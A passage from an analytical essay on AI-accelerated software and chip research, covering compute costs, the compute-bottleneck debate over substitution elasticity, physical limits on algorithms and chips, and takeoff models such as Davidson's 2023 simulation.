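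Even if Chen is right about design, the later stages would limit the effect. If design takes 18 months and the steps from tape-out to installation take another 12, cutting design to six months shortens the total from 30 months to 18, a reduction of 40%. A model that already treats AI's help with chip design as extra research input would also risk double counting that help if it shortened the delay for the same reason.

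Manufacturing is harder to speed up. A wafer goes through hundreds of steps, and AI cannot make the chemical reactions finish sooner. But wafers spend much of their time waiting for machines, and better scheduling could cut some of that waiting time. Factories can already move an urgent batch to the front of the queue, but this delays other batches.

Some delays are long mainly because of a lack of urgency. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, compared with one to two years for a typical project of that size. Second and Ho say that robots could speed up construction and AI could improve project designs, but they call this very speculative and do not expect lead times to fall enough to prevent a slowdown. Under partial automation, AI would mostly do the thinking, while people would still handle permits, machine deliveries and building work. Davidson and colleagues are more optimistic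 about the longer run, as they expect progress in the fastest parts of each loop to help shorten the other delays.

The time it takes to train a new model also delays the software loop, and AI cannot easily remove this delay. If software efficiency triples, a company could train last year's model in one month instead of three, but the model would be no better. Companies have generally chosen larger models over shorter runs. Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* reports Epoch AI figures showing that training runs for frontier models have become about 1.5 times as long each year since 2018.

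At today's pace, software efficiency doubles about every seven and a half months, so a three-month training run is an inconvenience. If AI made software progress four times as fast, efficiency would double in under two months, and researchers would find a much better method before a run using the old one finished. They could still improve models in the meantime through post-training and more efficient inference. Davidson and colleagues expect the returns to post-training to diminish eventually, after which training time would limit the speed of the software feedback loop.

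## Capital and experiment compute that each loop needs

How easily AI can double research input in software or hardware depends on what researchers have to buy besides thinking, but the comparison so far has mostly assumed that it is equally easy in both. Software teams need chips to run experiments, while chip teams need prototypes, process laboratories and, for some ideas, a new factory.

### What software research costs

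Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to the prospectus it published that October for its stock-market listing. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that at least $5.93 billion of this paid for training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude, about five times as much as a year earlier.

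AI companies spend more on compute than on staff. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and training, $2.7 billion on running models for customers, and $2.9 billion on staff and everything else. The estimate relies on press reports, but its compute total of $6.8 billion is close to the $7.3 billion from the prospectus, as reported in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast* (2026).

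Even if the whole $2.9 billion went to researchers, compute would be 59% of Anthropic's research spending. The same calculation gives 75% for MiniMax and 72% for Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies. Many employees do not work on research, so the true shares are higher. Epoch AI guessed that compute makes up two thirds of research costs when it corrected its estimates of software returns. Given these shares, that guess looks reasonable and may be slightly low.

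AI companies spend most of their research compute on experiments and other work besides final training runs. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and that the final training runs of its released models took only 9.6% of it. The rest went to trial runs at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. Final runs also took a minority of research compute at MiniMax (22.6%) and Z.ai (12.3%), even though companies behind the frontier can copy ideas that already work.

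AI labour is a new and fast-growing cost. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. An October entry in Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that spending on coding agents by OpenAI's researchers was doubling roughly every month, about the same rate. Both figures measure growth rather than level, and Cunningham and colleagues found almost no data on how much any company spends on AI labour for research.

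AI research agents and experiments run on the same chips. Anthropic describes its compute as one shared resource and says customers want more than it can supply. A company with a fixed number of chips can therefore add research agents only by taking compute from customers, training or the agents' own experiments.

### What chip research costs

Chip research probably spends more of its money on people. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses US National Science Foundation data in which labour accounts for about 70% of research spending in general, consistent with Davidson's 30% share for equipment.

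Chip companies' research budgets are large but not out of line with spending on software research. Nvidia reported spending $12.9 billion on research and development in the year to January 2025. In 2024, TSMC spent about $6.4 billion and ASML about €4.3 billion. The total is roughly $24 billion, about twice the yearly rate at which Anthropic alone was spending on training, research and internal use in early 2026. The chip companies' budgets have probably grown since 2024.

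Chips cost far more in production. In 2024, TSMC put the cost of three planned factories in Arizona at more than $65 billion, or over $20 billion each on average. A better design for an existing process avoids that cost but needs its own set of masks, which costs millions of dollars. Because physical trials are so expensive, chip teams do as much as they can in simulation.

AI companies then have to buy the chips. Tom's Hardware puts Anthropic's chip and cloud contracts at a total of about $800 billion, most of it for delivery over the next five to ten years. Anthropic would spend this money even if chips stopped improving, so not all of it is a cost of the hardware loop. When a better design goes on sale, much of the capital needed to deploy it is already in place. The extra cost of the loop is mainly the research, plus new equipment or factories for the improvements that need them.

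### What the cost shares do to AI's contribution

In the earlier comparison, which left out experiment compute, doubling AI labour raised research input by 41% in software and 27% in chips when AI did half of the thinking in both fields. If experiment compute accounts for two thirds of software research, the software increase falls to 12% (2^(0.5/3) ≈ 1.12).

Counting experiments therefore reverses the order of the two fields, so AI labour boosts chip research more than software research, provided that AI does at least as large a share of the thinking there. If AI does half of the thinking in software but less than about a quarter in chips, software still gets the larger boost.

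### The compute-bottleneck objection

These figures use the Cobb-Douglas formula, in which enough thinking can always make up for a lack of compute. Sceptics of the software loop doubt this, because researchers can't tell whether a new training method works until they run it, which takes chips. Once AI agents have made each experiment as efficient as possible, more agents don't help. Progress on a fixed set of chips then slows because ideas get harder to find.

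Researchers at Epoch AI made the argument more precise using the elasticity of substitution, θ, here between thinking and experiment compute. Oberfield and Raval had estimated an elasticity of 0.7 between labour and capital in US manufacturing. The Epoch researchers argued that if the same value held in AI research, acceleration from software alone would die out before efficiency had improved tenfold.

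For θ below 1, research on fixed chips has a maximum speed:

maximum speed = s^(−θ/(1−θ))

Here s is compute's share of research input today, and speed is a multiple of today's. With s = 0.5 and θ = 0.7, progress could be at most about five times as fast as it is now, no matter how many AI researchers a company had or how capable they were.

### Davidson's reply

Tom Davidson answered the objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He accepts the formula as a way to state the problem but doubts that values from manufacturing studies apply. The ratio of labour to capital in those studies varies only about twofold, while AI could multiply the amount of thinking in AI research by thousands. The studies also measure the effect of hiring more workers, not smarter or faster ones.

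Davidson also argues that most estimates of θ cover periods too short for firms to reorganise their work around a new mix of inputs. Over longer periods the estimates rise, and the Cobb-Douglas form fits long-run growth well. Reorganising a factory takes years, but he thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise their own work in days or weeks. This argument is less persuasive for partial automation, since people would still have to agree to the changes and carry out some of them.

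Davidson also argues that research needs experiments rather than compute as such. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. A sceptic could reply that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs matter, and that better algorithms don't allow more of them because companies use the savings to train larger models. Davidson points out that the largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute over the past ten years, so the world can run fewer of these near-frontier experiments, yet algorithmic progress did not slow down.

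That is strong evidence against a θ near zero for near-frontier experiments. It is weaker evidence against a moderate bottleneck, because the number of researchers grew quickly over the same years and could have made up for some of the missing experiments.

Davidson's remaining argument starts from the maximum speed. He lists things that unlimited AI researchers could do with today's chips, such as designing better experiments, stopping failing ones early and learning more from small ones. He therefore finds a maximum below ten times today's pace implausible and one below 30 times doubtful, so he puts θ between about 0.83 and 1. This judgement rests partly on conversations with AI researchers. His calculation also assumes that compute has a weight of one half. With a weight of two thirds, θ = 0.83 gives a maximum of 7.6 times today's pace instead of 32, which is below the level he finds plausible.

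Davidson estimates a 10% to 40% chance of a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year on existing hardware, despite the limited compute for experiments. He expects this limit to matter little until AI supplies many thousands of times as much research labour as people do, which is far more than partial automation provides.

### Whitfill and Wu's estimate

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated θ from AI companies' choices instead of borrowing a value from manufacturing. They collected 27 yearly observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to pay over this period. If companies can easily substitute compute for employees, they should have responded by buying much more compute per employee, and the size of the response gives θ.

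In the basic version, which measures compute in operations, the elasticity of substitution between thinking and compute (θ) is 2.58. At that value, the two would be good substitutes, and a lack of chips would not stop the software loop.

The other version measures compute by the number of near-frontier experiments it can support, so a company that trains models ten times as large needs ten times the compute to run the same number. In this version, θ is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If θ is zero, extra thinking adds nothing without extra experiments. The two versions therefore lead to opposite conclusions.

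The statistical uncertainty is large. When Whitfill and Wu allow for errors in their data, the range within two standard errors of the estimate is about 1.3 to 3.9 in the basic version and zero to about 0.7 in the near-frontier version. The second range includes the manufacturing value.

Research compute is the weakest part of the data. Whitfill and Wu had one press report, which put OpenAI's 2024 research spending at a third of its training spending, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. Denain and Wu later estimated that OpenAI's compute for everything except final training runs that year was about nine times its compute for the runs themselves. The two ratios may define research and training differently. A constant error in the ratio would not bias θ, but a ratio that changed over time would, and Whitfill and Wu warn that this could make the near-frontier estimate badly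 wrong.

In the near-frontier version, research compute is always a third of training compute, so training compute appears on both sides of the equation. The estimate of θ then depends only on whether, for a given amount of training compute, companies employed fewer people when pay was high relative to the price of compute. AI companies were growing as fast as they could hire, so their headcount may be weak evidence of how well compute replaces people.

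Whitfill and Wu find points in favour of each version. The basic version has better data, but if it were correct, adding training compute to the equation should not have changed the answer. Both also co-wrote the 2026 paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which calls the findings inconclusive, and that seems right. It proposes asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. A better but more expensive test would randomly vary how many researchers and how much compute each team gets.

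### An estimate from 2026

Cunningham and colleagues calculate how much each improvement in AI must add to research effort for software progress to sustain its own acceleration on fixed compute, which avoids choosing a value of θ. If returns to research are about 1 and the historical relationship between compute and scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index holds, each index point must add 15% to research effort.

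The estimate of the current figure compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic staff reported in 2026 that Claude made them about four times as productive. If AI gave them no benefit at the time of the older model, their productivity rose about 9% per point, well short of 15%.

The true figure is probably much lower. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and it applies only to work that people do. If thinking makes up a third of research input, a fourfold gain in thinking raises the total 1.6-fold, or about 3% per point. Cunningham and colleagues also stress that the effect has been growing, so an average over the past two years may understate what the latest models add.

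The software loop could sustain itself in about half of Tadepalli's simulations, but they leave out experiment compute. Including it would lower that share unless thinking can easily replace experiments.

### What a bottleneck would change

The table shows how much research input rises when thinking increases but the number of chips stays fixed, assuming compute accounts for two thirds of research input. The figures are illustrative and based on a formula used by Davidson and also by Whitfill and Wu.

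| θ between thinking and compute | 2.5 times the thinking | 10 times | 100 times | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 (near-frontier version) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.43 | 1.49 | 1.5 |
| 0.7 (manufacturing) | 1.31 | 1.73 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 0.83 (Davidson's lower value) | 1.33 | 1.9 | 3.1 | 7.6 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 1.36 | 2.2 | 4.6 | none |
| 2.58 (basic version) | 1.44 | 3.2 | 20 | none |

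A 2.5-fold increase is close to Kwa's central estimate of what AI now adds to the work of Anthropic's researchers. At that level, changing θ from 0.5 to 1 makes little difference. Compute's share of research matters more. Raising labour's weight from a third to the 55% that Kwa used increases the speedup from 1.36-fold to 1.65-fold.

The value of θ starts to matter once AI labour has grown about tenfold. If θ is 0.5, the software loop has by then made most of the gains possible with a fixed stock of chips, and another tenfold increase in AI labour would speed up a company's research by only 4%.

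If thinking and compute are strong complements, better chips would also be more valuable to software. Suppose θ = 0.5, AI has already raised thinking tenfold, and new chips give researchers 1.4 times the experiment compute. Research input rises by 37%, compared with 24% if thinking had stayed at today's level. With r = 1, software efficiency would eventually be 37% above its old trend. Combined with the chips' own factor of 1.4, this would multiply effective compute by about 1.9, and a model that treats the two fields as separate would leave out the software gain. If θ is 2.58, the same chips add only 13% to research input, because abundant thinking makes compute less important.

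This benefit depends on how companies use the new chips. If only near-frontier experiments count and a company also makes its training runs 1.4 times as large, it can run no more of these experiments than before. Better chips would relieve the bottleneck only if the company limited the growth of its largest models. A near-zero θ would therefore hurt the software loop, but the hardware loop would not necessarily produce software progress in its place.

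Software progress would also depend on chips if, as with the transformer, better algorithms help mainly in large training runs. Gundlach and others, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, found that pretraining algorithms improved 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. This difference could also arise because companies expected to grow and so looked for algorithms that work at large scale.

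### The spending loop

Companies have kept buying more chips, so they have not yet tested how well software research does on fixed compute. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, through both better chips and more of them. Dividing that by the 1.49-fold yearly gain in performance per dollar leaves a factor of about 2.2 for spending, or two thirds of the growth measured in doublings.

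| Measure | Growth in compute per year | Better chips | More spending | Spending's part of the growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World capacity, recent trend | 3.3-fold | 1.49 | 2.2 | 67% |
| World capacity, year to mid-2026 | 2.6-fold | 1.49 | 1.7 | 58% |
| Frontier training runs | 5.2-fold | 1.49 | 3.5 | 76% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 to first half of 2026 | about 5.7-fold | 1.49 | 3.8 | 77% |

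The last row assumes that Anthropic's chips improved at the market rate, which its accounts don't show. The split in every row is rough because chip prices also depend on scarcity, but spending is the larger part in each. Chip shipments can also jump by more than research can easily explain. Epoch AI reports that the total computing power of the Google TPUs shipped by Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, while the trend in performance per dollar is about 10% a quarter. A switch to a newer TPU could explain part of that jump.

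Only reinvested revenue counts towards the spending loop. In 2025, Anthropic's costs were about twice its revenue, so investors paid for much of its growth. But in the second quarter of 2026, its revenue was almost 15 times as high as a year earlier, while its compute and infrastructure costs were four times as high, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). It made its first operating profit that quarter, close to $1 billion. Revenue for each dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08.

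Anthropic's models now earn enough to pay for its current compute, so its spending loop is real, but the loop cannot keep strengthening at this rate. The share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers rose from 12% to 85% in a year, which leaves little room for another gain that large. Its five largest compute contracts will cost about $103 billion a year once the capacity arrives, while revenue is about $46 billion a year at the second-quarter pace. Anthropic held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $80.7B Net Loss* (2026), which would cover the gap for a couple of years. After that, it would need much more revenue or more money from investors.

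Crediting the growth in compute to the hardware loop overstates the loop's effect several times over. About two thirds of the growth would have happened even if chips had not improved. Most of the remaining third would have happened without AI's help, since chips improved at a similar rate before AI tools existed. If AI makes chip progress 10% faster, it adds only about 4% to compute in a year, while capacity more than triples.

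The software loop also feeds the spending loop. Customers pay more for better models, whether the improvement came from algorithms or larger training runs, and developers use the revenue to buy chips. Attributing the resulting growth in compute to hardware would count software's success as evidence for the hardware loop.

If spending kept growing 2.2-fold a year, it would rise more than 2,500-fold in ten years, which no industry could pay for. If that growth slowed, better chips would provide a growing share of new compute. The value of θ would also matter much more than it does now, because experiment compute would grow more slowly.

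## Limits to software and chip improvement

Real technologies have limits, but the idea production function allows a technology to improve forever as long as research input keeps growing. No algorithm will make a pocket calculator do the work of a top human expert, and every ordinary chip has to use some energy for each operation.

### How a ceiling enters a model

Modellers add a ceiling by making the returns to research, r, fall as the technology gets closer to it. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) uses a simple rule, in which r drops by the same amount each time the technology doubles and reaches zero at the ceiling:

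r = r₀ × (1 − d/D)

Here r₀ is the starting value of r, D is the number of doublings between the starting technology and the ceiling, and d is the number of doublings made so far. r falls to half its starting value after half of the D doublings.

A factor of ten is about 3.3 doublings. If software has 12 factors of ten left, each doubling lowers r by only 0.025 from a starting value of 1. If chips have two factors of ten left, each doubling lowers r by 0.75 from a starting value of 5.

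The table applies this rule to the earlier example, in which research input doubles once in both fields and every result reaches users immediately. It shows each technology's gain over its old trend.

| Years after the doubling | Software, no ceiling | Software, 12 factors of ten left | Chips, no ceiling | Chips, 6 factors left | Chips, 2 factors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.67 | 1.63 | 1.41 | 1.39 | 1.36 |
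| 3 | 1.96 | 1.81 | 2.48 | 2.25 | 1.91 |
| 5 | 2.00 | 1.75 | 3.85 | 3.07 | 2.19 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 1.58 | 8.19 | 4.45 | 2.13 |

In the first year, the ceilings make almost no difference. After ten years, a nearby ceiling cuts the chip gain from eightfold to about twofold. The gain peaks after about seven years and then shrinks as the old trend approaches the same ceiling. If chips have room for another hundredfold improvement, software leads for about 2.5 years instead of two. With a two-year delay for chips as well, software leads for 4.4 years, compared with 4.2 without ceilings. Ceilings therefore hardly affect how long software leads, but they could remove most of the long-run advantage of chips.

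A ceiling slows a loop sooner if the loop is only just strong enough to accelerate. Forethought's median r for software is 1.2 at the point of full automation, with about 11 factors of ten of improvement left before the ceiling. By its rule, r falls to 1 after a sixth of those factors of ten, a gain of about 70-fold, and progress then starts to slow. Forethought first estimated 1.7, then subtracted 0.5 for the software progress it expected by 2030. Gains made during partial automation therefore reduce the returns available to the loop later.

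Davidson's 2023 model for Open Philanthropy has ceilings on software efficiency and hardware price-performance, and returns to research worsen as either technology nears its ceiling. The model also caps hardware research spending at 1% of world output, or about $1 trillion a year. That is more than ten times what the industry spent in 2023, so spending could grow rapidly for a few years before reaching the cap.

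The shape of the decline is a guess, and Forethought thinks its rule could easily be very wrong in either direction. Returns might collapse far from the ceiling because further gains need enormous experiments, or they might hold up until software is within a factor of ten of the ceiling. In *GATE review*, which assesses Epoch AI's GATE model, Greenblatt listed the fall in software returns near the limits among the hardest and most important questions about the speed of AI progress.

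### Room left in software

Estimates of how far software can improve start from the human brain, which reaches expert ability with far less computation than AI training uses. A lifetime of human learning takes roughly 10²⁴ FLOP. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), written before GPT-6 came out, assumed that OpenAI would train that model with 10²⁹ FLOP and that each operation would be about as useful as one in the brain. On those assumptions, software would be five orders of magnitude less efficient than human learning. The paper adds another four to ten orders of magnitude for learning more efficiently than the brain, for a total of 9 to 15 and a midpoint of 12.

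The gains beyond the brain come from a list in the longer Forethought paper:

| Improvement on human learning | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| Far more training data than a person takes in over a lifetime | 10 to 100,000-fold |
| Only material relevant to the job | 3 to 10-fold |
| Better presented material | 3 to 300-fold |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100-fold |
| Combining the best of the variation between people | 3 to 10-fold |
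| Better learning rules than evolution found | 3 to 30-fold |
| Copies that share information directly instead of through language | 3 to 10-fold |

Multiplying these gains together gives 4 to 14 factors of ten. Forethought lowered the top of the range from 14 to 10 because some items may count the same gain twice.

The largest estimated gain depends on a rule from language models, which learn most efficiently from about 20 pieces of text per parameter (an adjustable number in the network). The brain has perhaps 10¹⁴ synapses but takes in only about 10⁹ pieces of data in 30 years, at one per second. If the same rule held for brains, a better balance between synapses and data would make learning more efficient by about 4.5 factors of ten. Brains may follow a quite different rule, in which case much of this gain would disappear.

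Gains this large have little historical precedent. The largest that Forethought found was a 100-fold reduction over three years in the compute needed to train a model like GPT-2. The estimate also describes how much more capability a fixed amount of compute could produce, so it doesn't imply that developers could train today's models with a trillionth of the compute.

### Room left in chips

The energy a chip uses per operation sets a firmer limit. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated it for CMOS, the transistor technology in nearly all of today's processors. They added up the energy that goes into switching transistors and into charging the wires between them:

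energy per operation = Q × N + c × L × N × V²

Q is the energy per switch, N the number of transistors that switch (and of wires that charge), c the wires' capacitance per unit of length, L the average wire length and V the voltage. For arithmetic on 4-bit numbers, the estimate uses ranges of 30 to 3,000 for N and 0.1 to 0.6 volts for V. Drawing values at random from such ranges gave a typical limit 207 times as efficient as Nvidia's H100, after adjusting for the H100's 16-bit arithmetic. That is 2.3 orders of magnitude, with a standard deviation of 0.7, so a limit anywhere from 40 to 1,000 times the H100's efficiency is plausible.

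Chips have probably achieved some of this improvement already. Their energy efficiency has doubled about every 2.7 years, and the H100 went on sale in 2022, so roughly a 75-fold improvement would still be possible today.

Better design could still make chips more efficient. Ho and colleagues roughly estimate that the H100 has ten times as many transistors per multiplication as the arithmetic requires. Simpler, more specialised chips could remove some of this excess using existing manufacturing processes, where better designs reach users soonest, but they would run fewer kinds of programs. Shrinking the circuits looks harder. The industry's roadmap projects that the spacing between transistor gates will fall only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037, and the wires' capacitance per unit of length barely changed between 2007 and 2022.

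Computation per dollar could improve by more than energy efficiency, because chips cost much more than the electricity they use. An H100 sold for about $30,000 in 2023, while running one for five years cost about $3,000 in electricity. If efficiency reached the 207-fold limit and chips were free, a dollar would buy about 2,300 times as much computation (3.4 orders of magnitude). Chips will never be free, so the possible improvement is smaller than that. Where computation is limited by the supply of electricity rather than by money, the energy limit applies directly.

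Forethought estimates that chips could improve by about six factors of ten if they move beyond the current paradigm. The estimate relies on Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. At that minimum, one joule is enough for about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures. With around ten erasures per 8-bit operation, a chip could do 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, compared with about 10¹³ today. This is optimistic for any ordinary chip, because Ho and colleagues estimate that storing a bit reliably takes 10 to 100 times Landauer's minimum. That removes one or two of the six factors before counting the energy used by wires. Reversible computing avoids erasing information and could in principle go further, but it would require very different hardware.

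### Room left in chip production

Forethought estimates the limit on the number of chips from the energy that could be used to run them. In early 2025, AI chips used between 0.1% and 0.3% of the world's electricity. Raising that share to between 10% and 30% would increase the energy for chips by two factors of ten. Solar power on Earth could increase the energy the economy captures about 3,000-fold, bringing the total increase to about five factors of ten. Capturing all the sun's output from space would add nine more.

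Only the first two factors matter for partial automation, because the others would require a vast industrial expansion. The stock of chips has grown several-fold since early 2025, so AI companies have already used part of the first two.

### How long the room would last

The next table shows each estimate divided by the current rate of progress, in doublings a year, and by three times that rate. For chip production, the rate of progress is the growth rate of spending on computation.

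| Field | Factors of ten left | Pace now (per year) | Years at today's pace | Years at three times the pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 12 (9 to 15) | 3-fold | 25 (19 to 31) | 8 (6 to 10) |
| Chip technology, current transistors | 2 | 1.45-fold | 12 | 4 |
| Chip technology, near Landauer's limit | 6 | 1.45-fold | 37 | 12 |
| Chip production, within today's electricity supply | 2 | 2.2-fold | 6 | 2 |
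| Chip production, solar power on Earth | 5 | 2.2-fold | 15 | 5 |

If energy efficiency sets the limit, chips that use current transistors could keep improving for about 18 years at their usual pace, or about six years at three times that pace.

These are the shortest possible times because progress slows along the way. Under Forethought's rule, if research input keeps growing at its usual rate, a field has covered only 63% of the distance by the date in the fourth column. For chips on current transistors, that means an 18-fold improvement after 12 years instead of 100-fold.

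Five years of progress at today's pace would use up a fifth of the room for improvement in software and two fifths of that in current chip technology. Chips, which have the higher returns to research, are therefore closer to their known limit. Spending growth looks the hardest to sustain, since a 2.2-fold yearly rise would bring AI to a tenth or more of the world's electricity use in about six years.

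### Three kinds of intelligence explosion

Davidson and colleagues combine the estimates of returns, delays and ceilings to assess three possible intelligence explosions. The probabilities below are their rough guesses at how likely progress would be to accelerate once AI does all the work involved.

| Explosion | What AI improves | Room, in factors of ten | Chance of acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
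| Software | Software only | about 12 | 50% |
| AI-technology | Software and chip technology | about 18 | 75% |
| Full-stack | Software, chip technology and chip production | about 23 (Earth's energy only) | 90% |

In recent years, a thousandfold increase in effective compute has produced about as much progress as the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3. The remaining room for improvement in software would therefore allow about four such steps, and improvements in chip technology would allow two more.

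"Three Types of Intelligence Explosion" suggests that if more than one explosion happens, the software explosion would come first, then the AI-technology explosion, then the full-stack one. Each loop keeps running when the next one starts, and better chips make new software improvements possible. If software improvements alone are too weak to cause an explosion, the AI-technology explosion could still happen, and if it doesn't, the full-stack one still could.

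The evidence best supports the software feedback loop coming first, since AI now appears to speed up software research more than chip research and software results reach users sooner. But AI tools already help with chip design, so the two loops will probably overlap during partial automation.

Weak returns seem more likely to limit the software feedback loop than a ceiling on software improvement. The returns are about 1, and lower if compute for experiments doesn't grow, while the ceiling is decades away at the current pace.

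Chip technology could make up for weak software returns. Its r is about 5, or 3.5 after allowing for physical equipment. If r starts at 3.5 and chips have a 100-fold improvement left, r would stay above 1 until chips had improved about 27-fold. Current transistors therefore leave enough room for an acceleration to begin, though a long one would need a new kind of hardware. Hardware delays would make the acceleration start slowly, and the 3.5 estimate may not hold if research becomes much faster.

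In chip production, if robots can build robots and factories, twice as many of them can build twice as much, so returns are about 1 even without better robots. Scarce materials would lower returns, and better robots would raise them. This doesn't apply under partial automation, because people still do most of the physical work. According to the forum essay *The industrial explosion*, AI could first direct human workers, which would enlarge the physical economy by a moderate factor before reaching the limits of what people can do. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* finds it plausible that automated AI research would bring very rapid gains in AI, but questions whether a large supply of expert AI workers is enough to bring new physical technology within a couple of years.

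Davidson and colleagues describe three scenarios. In the gradual one, only the full-stack explosion happens, and it starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024. In the bumpy one, a software explosion fades after a gain of about three factors of ten, and slower hardware-driven growth follows. In the rapid one, software gains six or more factors of ten within months and shortens the delays in hardware.

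Under Forethought's falling-returns rule, with 11 factors of ten of improvement left, software progress would need a starting r of about 1.4 to keep accelerating through three of them and 2.2 to keep accelerating through six. Forethought's range for r at full automation, 0.4 to 3.6, implies chances of roughly 45% and 20% of meeting these two thresholds.

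## Models that simulate both loops

Estimates that cover only one field leave out how the two loops affect each other. Better chips give software researchers more compute, and better algorithms give chip engineers more AI labour. Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model follows both fields step by step, Epoch AI's GATE includes them in a model of the world economy, and a 2026 model by Davidson and colleagues reduces their interaction to a single inequality.

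### Davidson's 2023 takeoff model

In Davidson's model for Open Philanthropy, each step of the simulation starts with the largest training run. The model converts the run's effective compute into the share of tasks AI can do. This share and the chips available to run the AI determine how much software and hardware research gets done. The research improves algorithms and chips, and the next step starts from the improved values.

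Both fields follow the same equations with different numbers:

| | Software research | Chip research |
|---|---|---|
| Doublings of the technology when total past research doubles | 1.25 | 5 |
| Growth in human research effort until "wake-up" | about 20% a year | about 5% a year |
| Growth after "wake-up" | 25% a year | 17% a year |
| Progress if that growth lasted long enough | 31% a year | 85% a year |
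| What AI labour cannot replace | Compute for experiments | Physical equipment |
| Delay before a result is usable | None | One year |

"Wake-up" is the point at which governments and large companies realise how much advanced AI is worth and invest as fast as they can. Davidson's text places it when AI can readily automate 6% of tasks, although a footnote says 3%. After wake-up, the share of the world's compute used to run AI for software research rises quickly to a cap of about 20%.

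Davidson assumed moderate bottlenecks, equivalent to an elasticity of substitution (θ) of about 0.67. If AI did half the tasks in a field, its research would rise at least twofold, and at most eightfold if AI labour were unlimited. The range would be 1.25-fold to about twofold if AI did 20% of the tasks, and 4-fold to 64-fold if it did 75%. His "wild guess" was that unlimited AI doing all the thinking would speed up chip research about 100-fold with no extra equipment.

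With Davidson's best-guess inputs, AI takes about 12 years to go from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks if only human investment drives progress. AI's help with research and economic growth shortens this to about five years. Most of the help comes late. Davidson found that he could reproduce the size of the speedup by simply assuming that progress runs at 1/x times its normal speed when people still do a share x of the tasks. Progress is then 1.25 times as fast when AI does 20% of the tasks, twice as fast at 50% and five times as fast at 80%. About 60% of the time between 20% and full automation passes before AI does half of the tasks.

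Davidson then ran the model 10,000 times with different inputs. In the median run, AI took 4.3 years to go from 20% to 100% of the tasks in software and chip research, and the middle 80% of runs took between 1.6 and 14.6 years. For tasks across the whole economy, the median was 2.9 years. Research takes longer because AI reaches 20% of research tasks earlier, when progress is still slow.

### Why chips nearly keep pace with software

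Davidson's slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, give median doubling times for several years before AI can do all cognitive tasks. The yearly gains in the table below are converted from those figures.

| Years before full automation | Computation per dollar doubles every | Yearly gain | Software doubles every | Yearly gain | World output doubles every |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
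| 10 | 3.1 years | 25% | 2.9 years | 27% | 21.1 years |
| 5 | 2.7 years | 29% | 2.4 years | 33% | 8.4 years |
| 2 | 1.2 years | 78% | 1.2 years | 78% | 2.4 years |
| 1 | 0.3 years | about 10-fold | 0.2 years | about 30-fold | 0.7 years |

Software is never far ahead. Rounding could account for much of the apparently large gap in the last row, because the doubling times there are so short.

The tie comes mostly from the inputs. When research grows steadily, the rate of progress is the returns to research multiplied by the growth rate of research. Software therefore starts at 1.25 × 20%, or 25% a year, and chips start at 5 × 5%, also 25%. Doubling research in both fields would at first double both speeds, so they would still be equal.

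After wake-up, human investment helps chips more than software. Growth in chip research more than triples, while growth in software research rises by only a quarter. But chips respond slowly because new research is small compared with the stock of past research. Davidson calculated that growth in total chip research would take about eight years to rise from 5% to 10% a year. AI helps software more, since software doesn't need equipment and has no one-year delay. But software also runs into diminishing returns sooner. These differences appear to roughly cancel out in the simulations.

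The equal start is an assumption that no longer fits the data. Most measurements available in 2023 suggested that software efficiency doubled every one to two years. Davidson used 2.5 years because he thought that algorithms for training very general AI might improve more slowly. Researchers now estimate that software efficiency triples each year, which means it doubles about every seven and a half months, while chips take nearly two years. A simulation that started from these rates would have software well ahead in the early years of partial automation.

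The slides contain another estimate that points the same way. It measures progress in factors of ten a year (a figure of 0.3 is a doubling each year) and starts from the trends of the previous decade:

| Source of effective compute | Previous decade | While AI goes from 20% to 100% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| More spending | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Cheaper compute | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Better algorithms | 0.4 | 0.8 |
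| Total | 1.0 | 1.3 |

In this calculation, AI doubles the speed of both fields. Software then accounts for about 60% of the growth and chips for 15%. Davidson therefore reached two answers about which field contributes more, mainly because he assumed different starting rates of software improvement. The second answer uses the more realistic rate, but it is a rough calculation, and the twofold speedup is a guess.

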